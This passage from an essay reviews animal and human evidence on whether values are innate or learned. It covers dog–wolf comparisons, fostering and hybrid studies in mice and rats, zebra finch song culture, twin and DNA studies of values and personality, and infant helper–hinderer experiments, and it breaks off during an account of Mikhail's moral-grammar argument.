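Dogs and wolves are a better comparison because they are close relatives and researchers can raise whole groups of them. Salomons and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs*, tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies. People cared for the wolves almost day and night from soon after birth, while the dogs stayed with their mothers and litters and had much less human contact. Even so, the dog puppies were more willing to approach strangers, looked at people's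 faces more and were better at finding food when a person pointed to it. The dogs did no better than the wolves on tests of memory and self-control.

The wolves had more human contact, which should have helped them, so a lack of it cannot explain why they did worse. Early separation from their mothers might have held them back, but dogs and wolves raised identically have shown a similar difference. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* cites several studies in which dogs looked at people more than wolves of the same age and upbringing did. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi et al., 2009) found that wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with their handler. Wolf pups also bit the handler more.

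In *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans*, wolves and dogs with similar upbringings were equally successful at working with a familiar person. But when the person led the way to the next task, dogs followed 70% of the time and wolves 42%. *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation* argues that dogs' cooperation with people grew out of wolves' cooperation with one another. If so, domestication may have changed the animals' willingness to follow more than their willingness to cooperate. Genes probably play a part in this. According to the 2025 review *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills*, some genetic variants associated with dogs' friendliness to people are also associated with extreme sociability in humans.

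### How two species of mice care for their young

Fostering can separate genes from upbringing more directly. *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice* (Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared deer mice with their close relatives, oldfield mice. Deer mice have many partners, and the fathers do little for their pups. Oldfield mice form pairs, and the fathers build nests, lick the pups and huddle over them as much as the mothers do.

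Bendesky and colleagues swapped pups between deer mice and oldfield mice and waited until the pups had young of their own. The fostered mice cared for their pups just as other members of their own species did, with two exceptions. Male deer mice raised by oldfield mice licked their pups less, and retrieved them less, than male deer mice raised by their own parents. Their upbringing had some effect, but it did not make them copy their devoted foster fathers. Fostering itself may be responsible, since the males they were compared with had not been fostered. Cox, So and Rissman (2013), in *Foster Dams Rear Fighters*, found that moving a male house mouse to another mother of the same strain could affect how aggressive he later became, depending on the strain.

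Bendesky and colleagues then crossed the two species and bred 769 second-generation hybrids, each with a random mix of the two species' DNA. They found 12 regions of the genome that affected parental care, eight of which had different effects in males and females. Some regions influenced several kinds of care and others only one. The region with the strongest effect on nest building contains the gene for vasopressin, a small signalling molecule in the brain. This gene is 2.8 times as active in deer mice as in oldfield mice in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control parenting. When the researchers put vasopressin into the brains of oldfield parents, the mice built poorer nests but otherwise cared for their pups as well as before. Genes can therefore alter one part of parenting without changing the rest.

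However, differences between groups of mice are not always genetic. In the wild, deer mice on islands differ greatly in aggression from those on the mainland. But when researchers raised the offspring of wild mice in the same laboratory, they found no heritable part to the difference, according to *Behavioral genetics and genomics*.

### Foster mothers and imprinting

Rats provide some of the best evidence that environment shapes behavior. Some rat mothers lick and groom their pups much more than others, and their daughters tend to do the same. In *Nongenomic transmission across generations of maternal behavior and stress responses in the rat* (1999), Francis, Diorio and colleagues moved newborn pups between the two kinds of mother. Females born to mothers that licked little but raised by mothers that licked a lot grew up less fearful and licked their own pups a lot, like the mothers that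 raised them.

Early care can affect later play, anxiety, fear and reproductive behaviour, according to *Interactions between Parents and Parents and Pups in the Monogamous California Mouse*. Care probably has these effects partly through chemical marks that change how active certain genes are. Experience can therefore teach an animal about particular dangers and also change how strongly it reacts to danger throughout its life.

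Licking depended on upbringing in the rats and on genes in the deer mice. These findings are compatible because the rats belonged to one species, while the mice belonged to two species that had evolved different ways of mating. As with Lewontin's plants, how much genes and upbringing matter depends on which genotypes and environments a study compares.

Early experience can also determine whom an animal wants to be with. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made *imprinting* famous in the 1930s with goslings that hatched in his care and followed him as if he were their mother. In a study by Kendrick and colleagues (1998), *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, goats raised newborn lambs and sheep raised newborn kids. The males grew up to prefer the company of their foster mother's species and its females as mates, and three years among their own kind did not change this. The females' preference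 for the foster species was weaker and disappeared within a year or two.

The males' preference is perhaps the result most like a value in these experiments, because it lasted and guided both whom they mated with and whom they spent time with. The environment determined what they preferred, but the tendency to choose mates that resemble their mothers, and the greater permanence of that preference in males than in females, seem to be built in rather than taught.

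### How zebra finches recovered a lost song

Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating adult males, and separate groups of songbirds can have their own dialects. A male that grows up without hearing song still sings, but badly. He draws out or stutters some notes, and his rhythm is irregular. If another young bird learned from him by simple copying, it would pick up the same faults.

Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, put each of 13 young males in a soundproof chamber with such an isolate as his only tutor. The pupils copied their tutors' syllables and invented none of their own, but they improved the song. They reproduced syllables shorter than about 230 milliseconds accurately and shortened the longer ones, in one case from 367 to 243 milliseconds. If a tutor repeated one syllable far too often, his pupils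 used it less than he did.

Some of these pupils then became tutors to new pupils, and so on for up to five generations. The researchers combined several features of each song into a score, in which normal birds averaged −0.4:

| Singers | Average score | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| First generation of pupils | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Later generations | 0.03 | 0.43 |

Within three or four generations the songs were close to normal, though not on every measure. For instance, the later birds still held their sounds longer than normal birds do.

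Fehér and colleagues describe the process with a simple model. In slightly simplified form, a pupil's song is:

P(next) = c × P(tutor) + B

P is the song's score, c is how strongly the pupil follows the tutor, and B is everything else, including the pupil's genes. If c were 1 and B were only random error, mistakes would build up and songs would drift without limit. If c is less than 1, each generation loses part of the tutor's peculiarities, and the scores settle around a level that depends on B and c.

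No female was present in the chambers to reward a better song. The researchers also started a small colony with one isolate male and three females, and its songs moved towards normal similarly, although a single colony is weak evidence. A zebra finch needs a tutor to sing well, but it copies some parts of the tutor's song more readily than others. This is an *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. A bias that hardly shows in one bird can shape a whole song culture if every generation has it.

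### Lehrman's objection to "instinct"

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman argued in *A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior* (1953) that calling a behaviour innate hides the question of how it develops. Lorenz and his followers often raised an animal alone and called whatever it still did instinctive. Lehrman replied that we have to ask what the animal was isolated *from*. A rat raised alone still has its own body, food and bedding, and may learn from all of them.

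One of his examples came from the psychologist Bernard Riess, who raised rats in cages without anything they could pick up or carry. When Riess later gave these rats nesting material, they did not build proper nests, which suggested that nest building depended on earlier practice with objects. But he had tested them in an unfamiliar cage, which had apparently distracted them. The Austrian zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt later found that inexperienced rats could build nests when he tested them in the cage where they lived.

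Lorenz gave a more general reply in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965). He argued that if a behaviour suits an animal's surroundings, the information behind it must come from either the animal's own experience or the evolution of its species. An experimenter can find out which by removing every chance for the animal to learn that information. Lehrman answered in 1970 that he and Lorenz were partly asking different questions. He wanted to know how each animal comes to have a behaviour, whereas Lorenz was asking why the behaviour fits the world.

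Both points apply to the newer experiments. Domjan's day-old rats had spent weeks in the womb, and he accepts that they could conceivably have learned something there, though he thinks genes are the more likely explanation. Cook and Mineka's monkeys had never encountered a snake, but they must have seen other long, thin things.

The finches are better evidence for Lorenz's view. Every young male in the colony descended from the isolate founder and could hear only him, his offspring and the females, which do not sing, so none could have copied a normal song from another bird. The isolates' long syllables were not too difficult to sing either, since the isolates sang them. The tendency towards normal song must have come from the learners, but Lehrman's question remains open because the experiment does not show how that tendency develops in a young bird's brain.

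## How much do genes explain of the differences between people's values?

Researchers cannot raise children in isolation or swap them between families, so they study human values by comparing twins, adopted children and, more recently, people's DNA. These comparisons test claim (b), that differences between learners come mainly from their environments. In twin studies of children's values, genes usually account for less than half of the differences, and the home the twins share usually accounts for much less than genes do. Most of the rest has no agreed explanation.

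Most of this research uses a set of ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Caring about other people (*self-transcendence*) is opposite power and achievement (*self-enhancement*). Independence and novelty (*openness to change*) are opposite security, conformity and tradition (*conservation*). Researchers have found much the same circle in many countries, although individuals differ widely in which values they put first.

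### What twins say they value

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of these values. In most of them, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but the range would start lower if it included estimates too small or uncertain to reach significance. The family environment generally had weaker effects than genes, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

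The youngest twins in this research were the seven-year-olds in *Values in Middle Childhood* (Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, 2015). In that study, 174 pairs of Jewish twins in Israel saw 20 cartoons of a character doing things such as helping others. Each child sorted the cartoons by importance, separately from their twin and with a different experimenter. Only two cartoons could go in the top group, so a child could not call everything very important.

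Genes accounted for 47% of the variance in self-enhancement, 31% in conservation and 29% in self-transcendence, and the non-shared environment accounted for the rest. The researchers found no genetic effect on openness to change, and attributed 19% of its variance to the shared environment and 81% to the non-shared environment.

Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that genes may affect openness later, when children have more freedom to explore. But heritability tends to fall with age for personality, though it rises for many other traits, according to Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) in *Personality Genomics*. Chance is a simpler explanation. Only 62 of the pairs were identical twins, and in a sample that small a correlation can easily be off by 0.2.

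Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, along with 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. Participants read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it very important to help those around them, and rated how much they resembled each one. The researchers compared each person's rating of a value with that person's average rating, which shows which values people put first rather than how highly they rate values in general.

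Including the parents made it possible to ask *why* children resemble them. The twins provide an estimate of the genetic effect, which predicts how alike parents and children should be if parents pass on only genes. Any further resemblance suggests that parents also influence their children's values through the home. Here are the results for five of the eight values in the study:

| Value | Genes | Parents' influence through the home | Parents' genes and home combined | Other environment that twins share | Non-shared environment |
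|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 40% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 57% |
| Achievement | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Power | 21% | 3% | 5% | 13% | 58% |
| Hedonism | 12% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Security | 0% | 4% | 0% | 11% | 85% |
| Average of all eight | 26% | 1% | 1% | 7% | 65% |

The "combined" column covers cases in which parents pass on genes for a value and also provide a home that encourages it. The last column includes measurement error. When Kandler and colleagues corrected for that error, the average for genes rose to 37% and the average for the non-shared environment fell to 50%, but parents' influence through the home stayed at about 1%.

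That 1% is less surprising given how little the children resembled their parents. On the scale from openness to conservation, the correlations between parents and children were between 0.10 and 0.18, and genes accounted for 41% of the children's differences. Each parent passes on half of their DNA, so genes alone should produce a correlation of about 0.2, which is enough to explain the resemblance without any influence from the parents' example.

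This reasoning assumes that the same genes affect values at age nine and at forty. If they don't, genes would explain less of the resemblance between parents and children, and parents' example could explain more. But the resemblance is weak, since a correlation of 0.18 means that one parent's score predicts only about 3% of the variance in the children's scores, even if genes play no part.

Parents might still teach values in ways that this method misses. They may want their children to hold different values from their own, in which case comparing the two would not reveal their influence. Nearly all parents may also teach the same values. Parents and children alike rated power lowest of the eight values and benevolence far higher. If almost every German family teaches children to put kindness above power, that teaching could have a large effect on every child without creating differences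 between them.

All these results also concern what people say they value. Nobody checked whether the children who ranked helping others highest were more helpful than the rest.

### Religion and politics

The family home often matters more for religion, tradition and social attitudes than for other values. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study by Button and colleagues that followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood. In adolescence, the environment the twins shared, including their home, accounted for 44% of the differences in their religious values, and genes accounted for 29%. By young adulthood the two shares were about equal, at 37% and 41%.

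Parents may find it easier to pass on a religion than a love of adventure because much of religion is visible practice. Children in observant Jewish families say prayers before meals, go to synagogue and do not watch television on the Sabbath. In the Israeli study, children from religious families cared more about conservation and less about openness than other children did. Uzefovsky and colleagues argue that religion probably shapes these values, because seven-year-olds do not choose their family's religion. But parents whose genes incline them towards tradition could pass on both the genes and the religion.

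The twin analysis in the same study found no effect of the shared environment on conservation, which seems to contradict the difference between religious and non-religious families. That difference may be too small for this kind of analysis to detect with 174 pairs of twins.

Kandler and colleagues note that twin studies of adults have found conservatism, nationalism and negative attitudes towards minorities to be partly heritable. Couples tend to be alike in politics and religion, which can make the formulas used in twin studies overstate the effect of the shared environment. Part of the 44% of differences in religious values attributed to the shared environment could therefore be genetic.

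### Personality and DNA

Studies of personality are much larger than studies of values. Most measure the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood) and openness to experience. These traits are habits of thinking, feeling and acting, so studies of them give only indirect evidence about values. Agreeableness, which covers compassion, respectfulness and trust, is probably the closest to a moral value.

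Twin studies typically put the heritability of personality at 30–60%, a range that includes the 49% average Polderman and colleagues (2015) found across all traits in their analysis of twin studies. Vukasović and Bratko's analysis of more than 100,000 people, cited in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, put the heritability of personality at about 40%. Family and adoption studies give lower figures, typically about 30%, according to *Analysis of Serotonin Transporter Gene 5-HTTLPR Polymorphism*.

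Growing up in the same home does not seem to make people more alike in personality. Adoption tests this directly, because adopted children are not closely related genetically to the other children in the home. If a shared upbringing made people's personalities more alike, these children should resemble one another. Schwaba and colleagues report that sharing an environment typically has no effect on personality.

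Geneticists search for the genes involved using *genome-wide association studies*, which test millions of places in people's DNA, one at a time, for a link with a trait. The largest such study of personality, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (Schwaba et al., 2026), combined data from 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each trait, and found 1,260 genetic variants linked to personality.

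Each variant has a tiny effect. According to a preprint of the same study, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (2025), one copy of a typical variant linked to extraversion would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 50.35th. Together, all the common variants explain between 4.8% of the variance (for agreeableness) and 9.3% (for extraversion). A press report in Nature Asia (2026) gives 7.4–10.6%, which matches a calculation in the preprint that lets genes have different effects in different groups of participants.

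Poor questionnaires reduce all of these figures. The preprint estimated that common variants would explain 10.5–16.2% of the variance if researchers could measure personality perfectly. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that nobody has ever measured personality perfectly, and proposed correcting the estimates only to the level of a good questionnaire. The published paper gives 9.3–13.3% for questionnaires of typical reliability.

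The same referee complained that some authors "gleefully cite" these low figures as evidence for the blank slate, while others use the highest twin estimates to argue that upbringing has no effect. Neither conclusion follows from these estimates. Common variants are only part of the genome, so rarer ones might matter even if common ones explained nothing. No heritability figure can show whether people start without values.

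### The same genes within families

A variant can be linked to a trait without affecting it. People from the same region tend to share both variants and customs, and parents' genes can affect the home they provide. Schwaba and his collaborators therefore compared fraternal twins, who grow up in the same home but inherit different variants by chance.

The researchers gave each twin a polygenic score for each trait and checked whether the twin with the higher score also scored higher on the trait itself. The polygenic scores predicted personality just as well within pairs of twins as between unrelated people, but such scores for educational attainment are only about 60% as predictive within families.

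The researchers also used DNA from 34,506 Icelanders and their parents to separate the variants that parents passed on from those they did not. The inherited variants accounted for about 96% of the genetic score's power to predict personality, compared with 75% for education.

In Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* (2026), Michel Nivard, one of the researchers, says that these results basically rule out any simple social process by which parents directly influence personality. This goes too far, because the test can detect parental influence only if it is correlated with the variants in the polygenic score. For example, if strict parents made their children more anxious, but strictness was unrelated to those variants, the test would miss the effect. The adoption studies are better evidence that parents have little effect of this kind.

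The genetic effects also differ slightly within and between families. The genetic correlation between the two sets of results, which would be 1 if the effects were identical, averaged 0.86 in the preprint and was clearly below 1 for neuroticism (0.75) and agreeableness (0.79). The genetics of agreeableness also varied more between countries and questionnaires than those of other traits.

Schwaba and colleagues suggest in their review that culture may affect which behaviour counts as agreeable. If people in one country see sarcasm as friendly teasing and people in another see it as rude, the same genes for sarcasm will be linked to different agreeableness scores in the two countries. Linking genes to values such as kindness or respect could be even harder, since people also disagree about what those values require.

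### The missing heritability

Common genetic variants explain roughly 10% of the variance in personality, while twin studies attribute about 40% to genes. Geneticists call this gap *missing heritability* and find it for nearly every trait. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes an extreme case, in which the heritability estimate for behaviour problems was 58% from twins and 6% from common variants.

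Some of the missing heritability may come from rare variants, which most studies do not measure, or from genes that have an effect only in combination. Short questionnaires also make the DNA estimates too low. Twin studies, in turn, may overestimate heritability. Nivard says that identical twins tend to rate their personalities as more alike for reasons unrelated to their genes.

DNA estimates can also be too high. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues, 2026) used DNA from Norwegian mothers, fathers and children. Based on the children's DNA alone, common variants seemed to explain 31% of the differences in scores on national school tests at age ten. Accounting for the parents' genes lowered the figure to 22%. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health, in *The MoBa cohort study provides a clearer picture* (2026), says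 that part of the original figure may reflect family and environmental factors.

We should not attribute the whole drop to parenting, though. The estimate for height fell even more, from 35% to 22%, and parents probably can't do much to make a well-fed child taller. Corfield and colleagues point out that the same pattern can arise when couples resemble each other or when parts of the population differ genetically. For depressive symptoms the estimate rose from 6% to 11%, but both figures are very uncertain.

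In 2025, Wainschtein and colleagues tested whether rare variants could account for the gap. As Scott Alexander explains in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, they had the complete DNA sequences of 347,630 British people and measurements of 34 traits, most of them physical. They first estimated heritability from how much more alike close relatives were than distant ones. Then they compared people who were not close relatives. By chance, some pairs of strangers share slightly more DNA than others, and if those pairs are also more alike in a trait, the variants they share probably affect that trait.

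The DNA method recovered about 88% of the heritability that the researchers had estimated from relatives. But those estimates from relatives were only about 60% as high as the estimates from typical twin studies. As a result, both sides of the dispute said the findings supported them.

### What the two sides make of it

The geneticist Sasha Gusev thinks the twin studies are wrong. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, Gusev compares three ways of estimating heritability from DNA:

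- A study in Iceland used only the part of each person's DNA that chance determined, given their parents' DNA.
- A study with the company 23andMe used the chance differences in how much DNA siblings share.
- Wainschtein and colleagues used the complete DNA sequences of people who were not close relatives.

The three methods have different weaknesses and the teams studied different people, but each method gave an average heritability of about 30%. Twin studies of the same traits give an average of 50–60%, so Gusev concludes that twin studies overestimate heritability by a factor of about two.

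Gusev also argues that neither rare variants nor interactions between genes can explain the difference. Wainschtein and colleagues found that 760 million extremely rare variants added only about 0.12% to their estimates. The sibling method counts interactions between genes as part of heritability, while the Icelandic method largely does not. If these interactions mattered much, the sibling estimates should be higher, but on average they were not. Body mass index is an exception, with sibling estimates of 39–55% and an Icelandic estimate of roughly 30%.

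Their opponents, whom Alexander calls hereditarians, think twin studies are about right. They argue that Wainschtein and colleagues tested whether DNA could account for the similarity between relatives, and it mostly could. They also blame poor measurement for some of the low figures. For example, the participants took only a short intelligence test, and about 39% of the variance in its scores was probably noise. DNA explained 33% of the total variance, which is roughly 55% of the variance that wasn't noise.

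Gusev has a good reply on intelligence, because where people live seems to have raised the estimate of how much DNA explains. At first, DNA appeared to explain 48–61% of the variance in intelligence and education. This fell to 32–34% after the researchers allowed for ancestry and for people in the same area having similar DNA, though nobody knows whether they corrected too little or too much. The same corrections hardly changed the estimate for height.

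The hereditarians' best argument is that the new estimates fall as far below the twin estimates for traits such as white blood cell count as they do for behaviour. Critics' usual explanations for misleading twin results, that couples resemble each other or that social groups differ, are harder to apply to these traits, since nobody chooses a spouse for their white blood cell count. It is also hard to see how treating identical twins alike would give them similar blood counts. Alexander finds these traits the most confusing part of the dispute and concludes that nobody has won. *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* adds that adoption studies give similar estimates to twin studies, though somewhat lower ones for personality.

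The psychologist Eric Turkheimer takes a third position in *Missing Heritability Revisited*. He agrees that twin estimates were almost certainly too high but denies that each trait has one true heritability. This fits with Lewontin's point that a trait's heritability depends on the population and its surroundings.

Gusev presents strong evidence that twin studies overestimate heritability on average, but most of it comes from physical traits, and individual traits can differ widely from the average. In the studies that Gusev reviewed, common variants accounted for about 85% of the heritability that DNA methods found. If the same were true of personality, its total heritability would be about 11–16%, far below even the adoption estimates. But personality may be unusual. Identical twins are often more than twice as alike in personality as fraternal twins, which suggests that combinations of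 genes matter. In the German study, the correlations for benevolence were 0.45 for identical twins and 0.12 for same-sex fraternal twins. Something that only identical twins share must explain this gap, and it could be a full set of gene combinations or the experience of being an identical twin.

### What this means for upbringing

Whichever side is right, genes affect how people behave. *In Defence of Behavioral Genetics* (Visscher, 2026) argues that humans would be a very strange exception if their genes had no effect on behavior, since breeders have produced herding dogs and tame foxes by choosing which animals reproduce. Comparisons of fraternal twins are more direct evidence, because chance decides which genetic variants each twin inherits, and those variants help predict the twins' personalities.

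It might seem that if genes matter less than twin studies suggest, upbringing must matter much more. A simple example shows why this does not follow. Suppose that identical twins have a correlation of 0.50 for a trait and fraternal twins 0.25. The usual formulas attribute 50% of the variance to genes and none to the shared environment. Now suppose that Gusev is right and the true share for genes is 25%:

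| | Twin studies are right | Twin estimates are twice too high |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 50% | 25% |
| Shared environment | 0% | 12.5% |
| Non-shared environment | 50% | 62.5% |

Fraternal twins share half of the genetic effect, so genes would now account for only 0.125 of their correlation of 0.25, and the shared environment would have to account for the other 0.125. Identical twins would be more alike than this predicts, perhaps because people treat them alike. Ordinary brothers and sisters don't have that experience, so for them half of what the formulas attributed to genes would move to the environment, and half of the amount moved would go to the non-shared environment.

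Family upbringing would therefore explain one-eighth of the differences instead of none. This is enough to matter, but much less than most parents would expect. For personality, even one-eighth may be too high an estimate, because adoption studies find little similarity between unrelated children who grow up together. Religion remains an exception. These studies also include few children from extremely neglectful or violent homes.

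The non-shared environment accounts for the largest share of the differences in the German study and at least half of the total in both columns of this example, but researchers know little about what it contains. Kandler and colleagues suggest that twins may have different friends, go through different events or react differently to the same parents. The category also includes measurement error and chance events in brain development. So if 60% of the differences in a value are not genetic, we can't conclude that children learned 60% of those differences from the people around them.

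Genetic differences in values can also arise partly through learning. Schwaba and his collaborators found that people with genes linked to openness tended to move to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods by middle age. Living there may make them more open still. This would be another case of gene–environment correlation, which twin studies count as genetic.

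## Do infants prefer kindness before anyone has taught them to?

Twin studies would miss a value that every baby is born with, so researchers test claim (a), that learners start without values, by studying babies. Locke thought newborns prefer some sensations to others but have no opinion about how people should treat one another. If babies favoured kind characters before they had much chance to learn what kindness is, his account would be incomplete.

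In *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013), the psychologist Kiley Hamlin argues for an "innate moral core", an unlearned sense of right and wrong that lasts throughout life and limits how experience can change a person's morality.

### The helper and the hinderer

The best-known evidence comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. In the experiment, babies watched a puppet show performed with wooden shapes that had eyes. A red circle tried twice to climb a hill and slid back each time. On its third try, either a "helper" pushed it up from below or a "hinderer" pushed it down from above. The babies watched both endings repeatedly until they began to lose interest. Then an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer and noted which one they reached for.

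Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Other babies showed no preference after seeing the same pushes applied to an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself. In a third version, most babies chose the helper over a neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering.

In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association* (2012), Damian Scarf and his colleagues point out that the climber in the videos of the experiment bounced up and down when it reached the top, and babies may simply like bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom of the hill instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that babies cannot tell that the climber wants to reach the top of the hill unless it looks towards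 it. In Hamlin's own experiments, the direction of the climber's gaze mattered more than the bouncing.

### Other laboratories try it

Some other researchers could not repeat the results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice with a different show, in which one puppet helps another open a box and a third stops it. In the original study with that show, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, but neither attempt confirmed the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers*, used the hill show again, with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

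A few small studies could fail to find the preference by chance. Margoni and Surian, in *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents* (2018), combined the studies available at the time and estimated that about two-thirds of infants choose the kinder character, or 64% after correcting for unpublished studies. This is much lower than the 93% in the first experiment, but still a clear preference.

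ManyBabies, an international network of infant laboratories, then ran a much larger test. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 babies at 37 laboratories on five continents after publishing their plan. They could use data from 567 of the babies, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Some saw the helper and hinderer, while others saw the same pushes applied to a lifeless object.

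In the first group, 49.34% of babies chose the helper. In the second, 55.85% chose the character that had pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. If about half of the 567 babies saw the helper and hinderer, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, so a true rate of even 64% is very unlikely for this procedure. The result is also hard to attribute to rivals misunderstanding the method, because Hamlin co-authored the study.

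Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, suggest several reasons for the failure:

- The hill may be a poor choice of scene, since a show about a lost ball has produced stronger results.
- Reaching gives each baby only one choice, whereas researchers can measure looking over a longer period.
- The babies had to reach in front of a stranger, and many had met few strangers because the tests took place soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

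The explanation about lockdowns is an untested guess. The point about the hill may be right, but it also weakens the 2007 experiment, which used the hill and reported an almost unanimous preference.

Woo and colleagues did get a positive result with the ball. They tested 24 eleven-month-olds at home over video calls. A toy bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit rolled it back while another ran off with it. After each rabbit had done this four times, both appeared on the screen for 30 seconds. The babies looked at the helpful rabbit for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the other for 6.6 seconds, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helpful one.

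The preference weakened or disappeared when a rabbit acted out of character once in five turns. When that act came last, 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the rabbit that had been kinder overall, and one of three analyses showed a preference. When it came first, 35 of 69 did, and no analysis showed a preference. If babies do judge character, they seem to need unusually consistent behavior to do it.

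Margoni and Tan's *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* (2026) updates the earlier meta-analysis, combining 181 results from published and unpublished studies. Woo and colleagues take it as support for a robust overall preference. Averages in this field have ranged from 58% to 68%. An average over many kinds of show can be above chance even if the hill show has no effect, so it does not contradict ManyBabies. But this average depends on many small studies, and it may be too high if researchers were more likely to stop, or to leave babies out, when the results disappointed them. *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate covers Hamlin's own recent difficulty repeating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online.

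### Five-day-old babies

Even if six-month-olds prefer helpers, they could have learned to, because people have already fed them, comforted them and handed back their toys thousands of times. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) therefore tested 90 babies, five days old on average, at a hospital in Catania, Italy.

Each baby sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen that twice showed two looping animations side by side, for up to a minute each time. The characters were plain grey balls. In the first experiment, one ball moved up to another in one animation and backed away from it in the other. The second experiment used a simple version of the hill scene. In the comparison groups, one ball moved as before but the other was a lifeless object.

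| Animations | Time on approach or helping | Time on avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

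The babies could hardly have learned this. Nothing in the womb resembles a ball on a slope, and people who approach a newborn may cuddle it or prick it for a blood test.

However, the groups were small and all the babies came from one hospital. The researchers also planned to repeat the comparison with the lifeless ball, but the lead researcher moved to another university and lost access to newborns. In the second experiment, almost all of the preference for helping came from the first minute; in the second minute, the babies looked at the two animations about equally.

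The babies might also have been responding to how the balls moved together. A helper moves uphill, in the direction the climber is trying to go, while a hinderer pushes against the climber. In the comparison groups, the ball was lifeless and wasn't trying to go anywhere, so comparing the groups cannot show whether the babies preferred help or matching movement. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the preference is moral or merely social.

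### Looking, preferring and valuing

People also look for a long time at things they dislike, such as car crashes, so a long look may not show a preference. Researchers interpret long looks in different ways. In the 2007 experiment, ten-month-olds looked longer when the climber approached the hinderer than when it approached the helper, and Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom took this as surprise. Geraci and colleagues take newborns' longer looks at helping as a preference. Reaching is better evidence of what a baby wants, but babies in the ManyBabies study did not reach for the helper more often than the hinderer.

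A baby might prefer helpers without valuing kindness. Locke's highwaymen would also prefer a helpful accomplice. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom argue that the babies they tested were more like impartial judges, because they had never dealt with the characters. Goldman, in *origins of morality puppet show style*, quotes them calling this a "crucial component of genuine moral judgements". But bystanders can have selfish reasons to notice who is helpful, since they may need help next. Their 2007 paper says that all social animals benefit from knowing who might help or harm them.

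*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) raises another possibility, that when babies see one puppet help another, they conclude that the two are close. They could then expect the helper to be kind to its friend without thinking that it is kind in general.

If babies valued kindness, we would expect them to act kindly in many situations, even when they had to give something up. But six-month-olds can do little for anyone, and by the time children can help, adults have begun to teach them. According to *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system*, young children around the world are eager to join in with adults' chores, and there is evidence that children who receive more encouragement and praise early in their second year help more, both then and later. Parents may also praise some children more because those children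 already help more, so this link does not show how much of the helping comes from praise.

### Do children see enough to learn moral rules?

Nativists also have an argument that does not depend on experiments with babies. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to learn grammar without built-in guidance, and the legal scholar John Mikhail applies the same reasoning to moral rules.

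Mikhail's main examples are the trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think a bystander may turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. But most think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Mikhail thinks the judgments differ because people treat harm used as a means differently from harm that is only a side effect. Few people can state this rule, so they probably weren't taught it explicitly.

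The argument has four steps:

1. People judge unfamiliar cases in consistent ways, and the best explanation is that they follow detailed rules that they often cannot state. Even three- and four-year-olds take a person's intentions into account.
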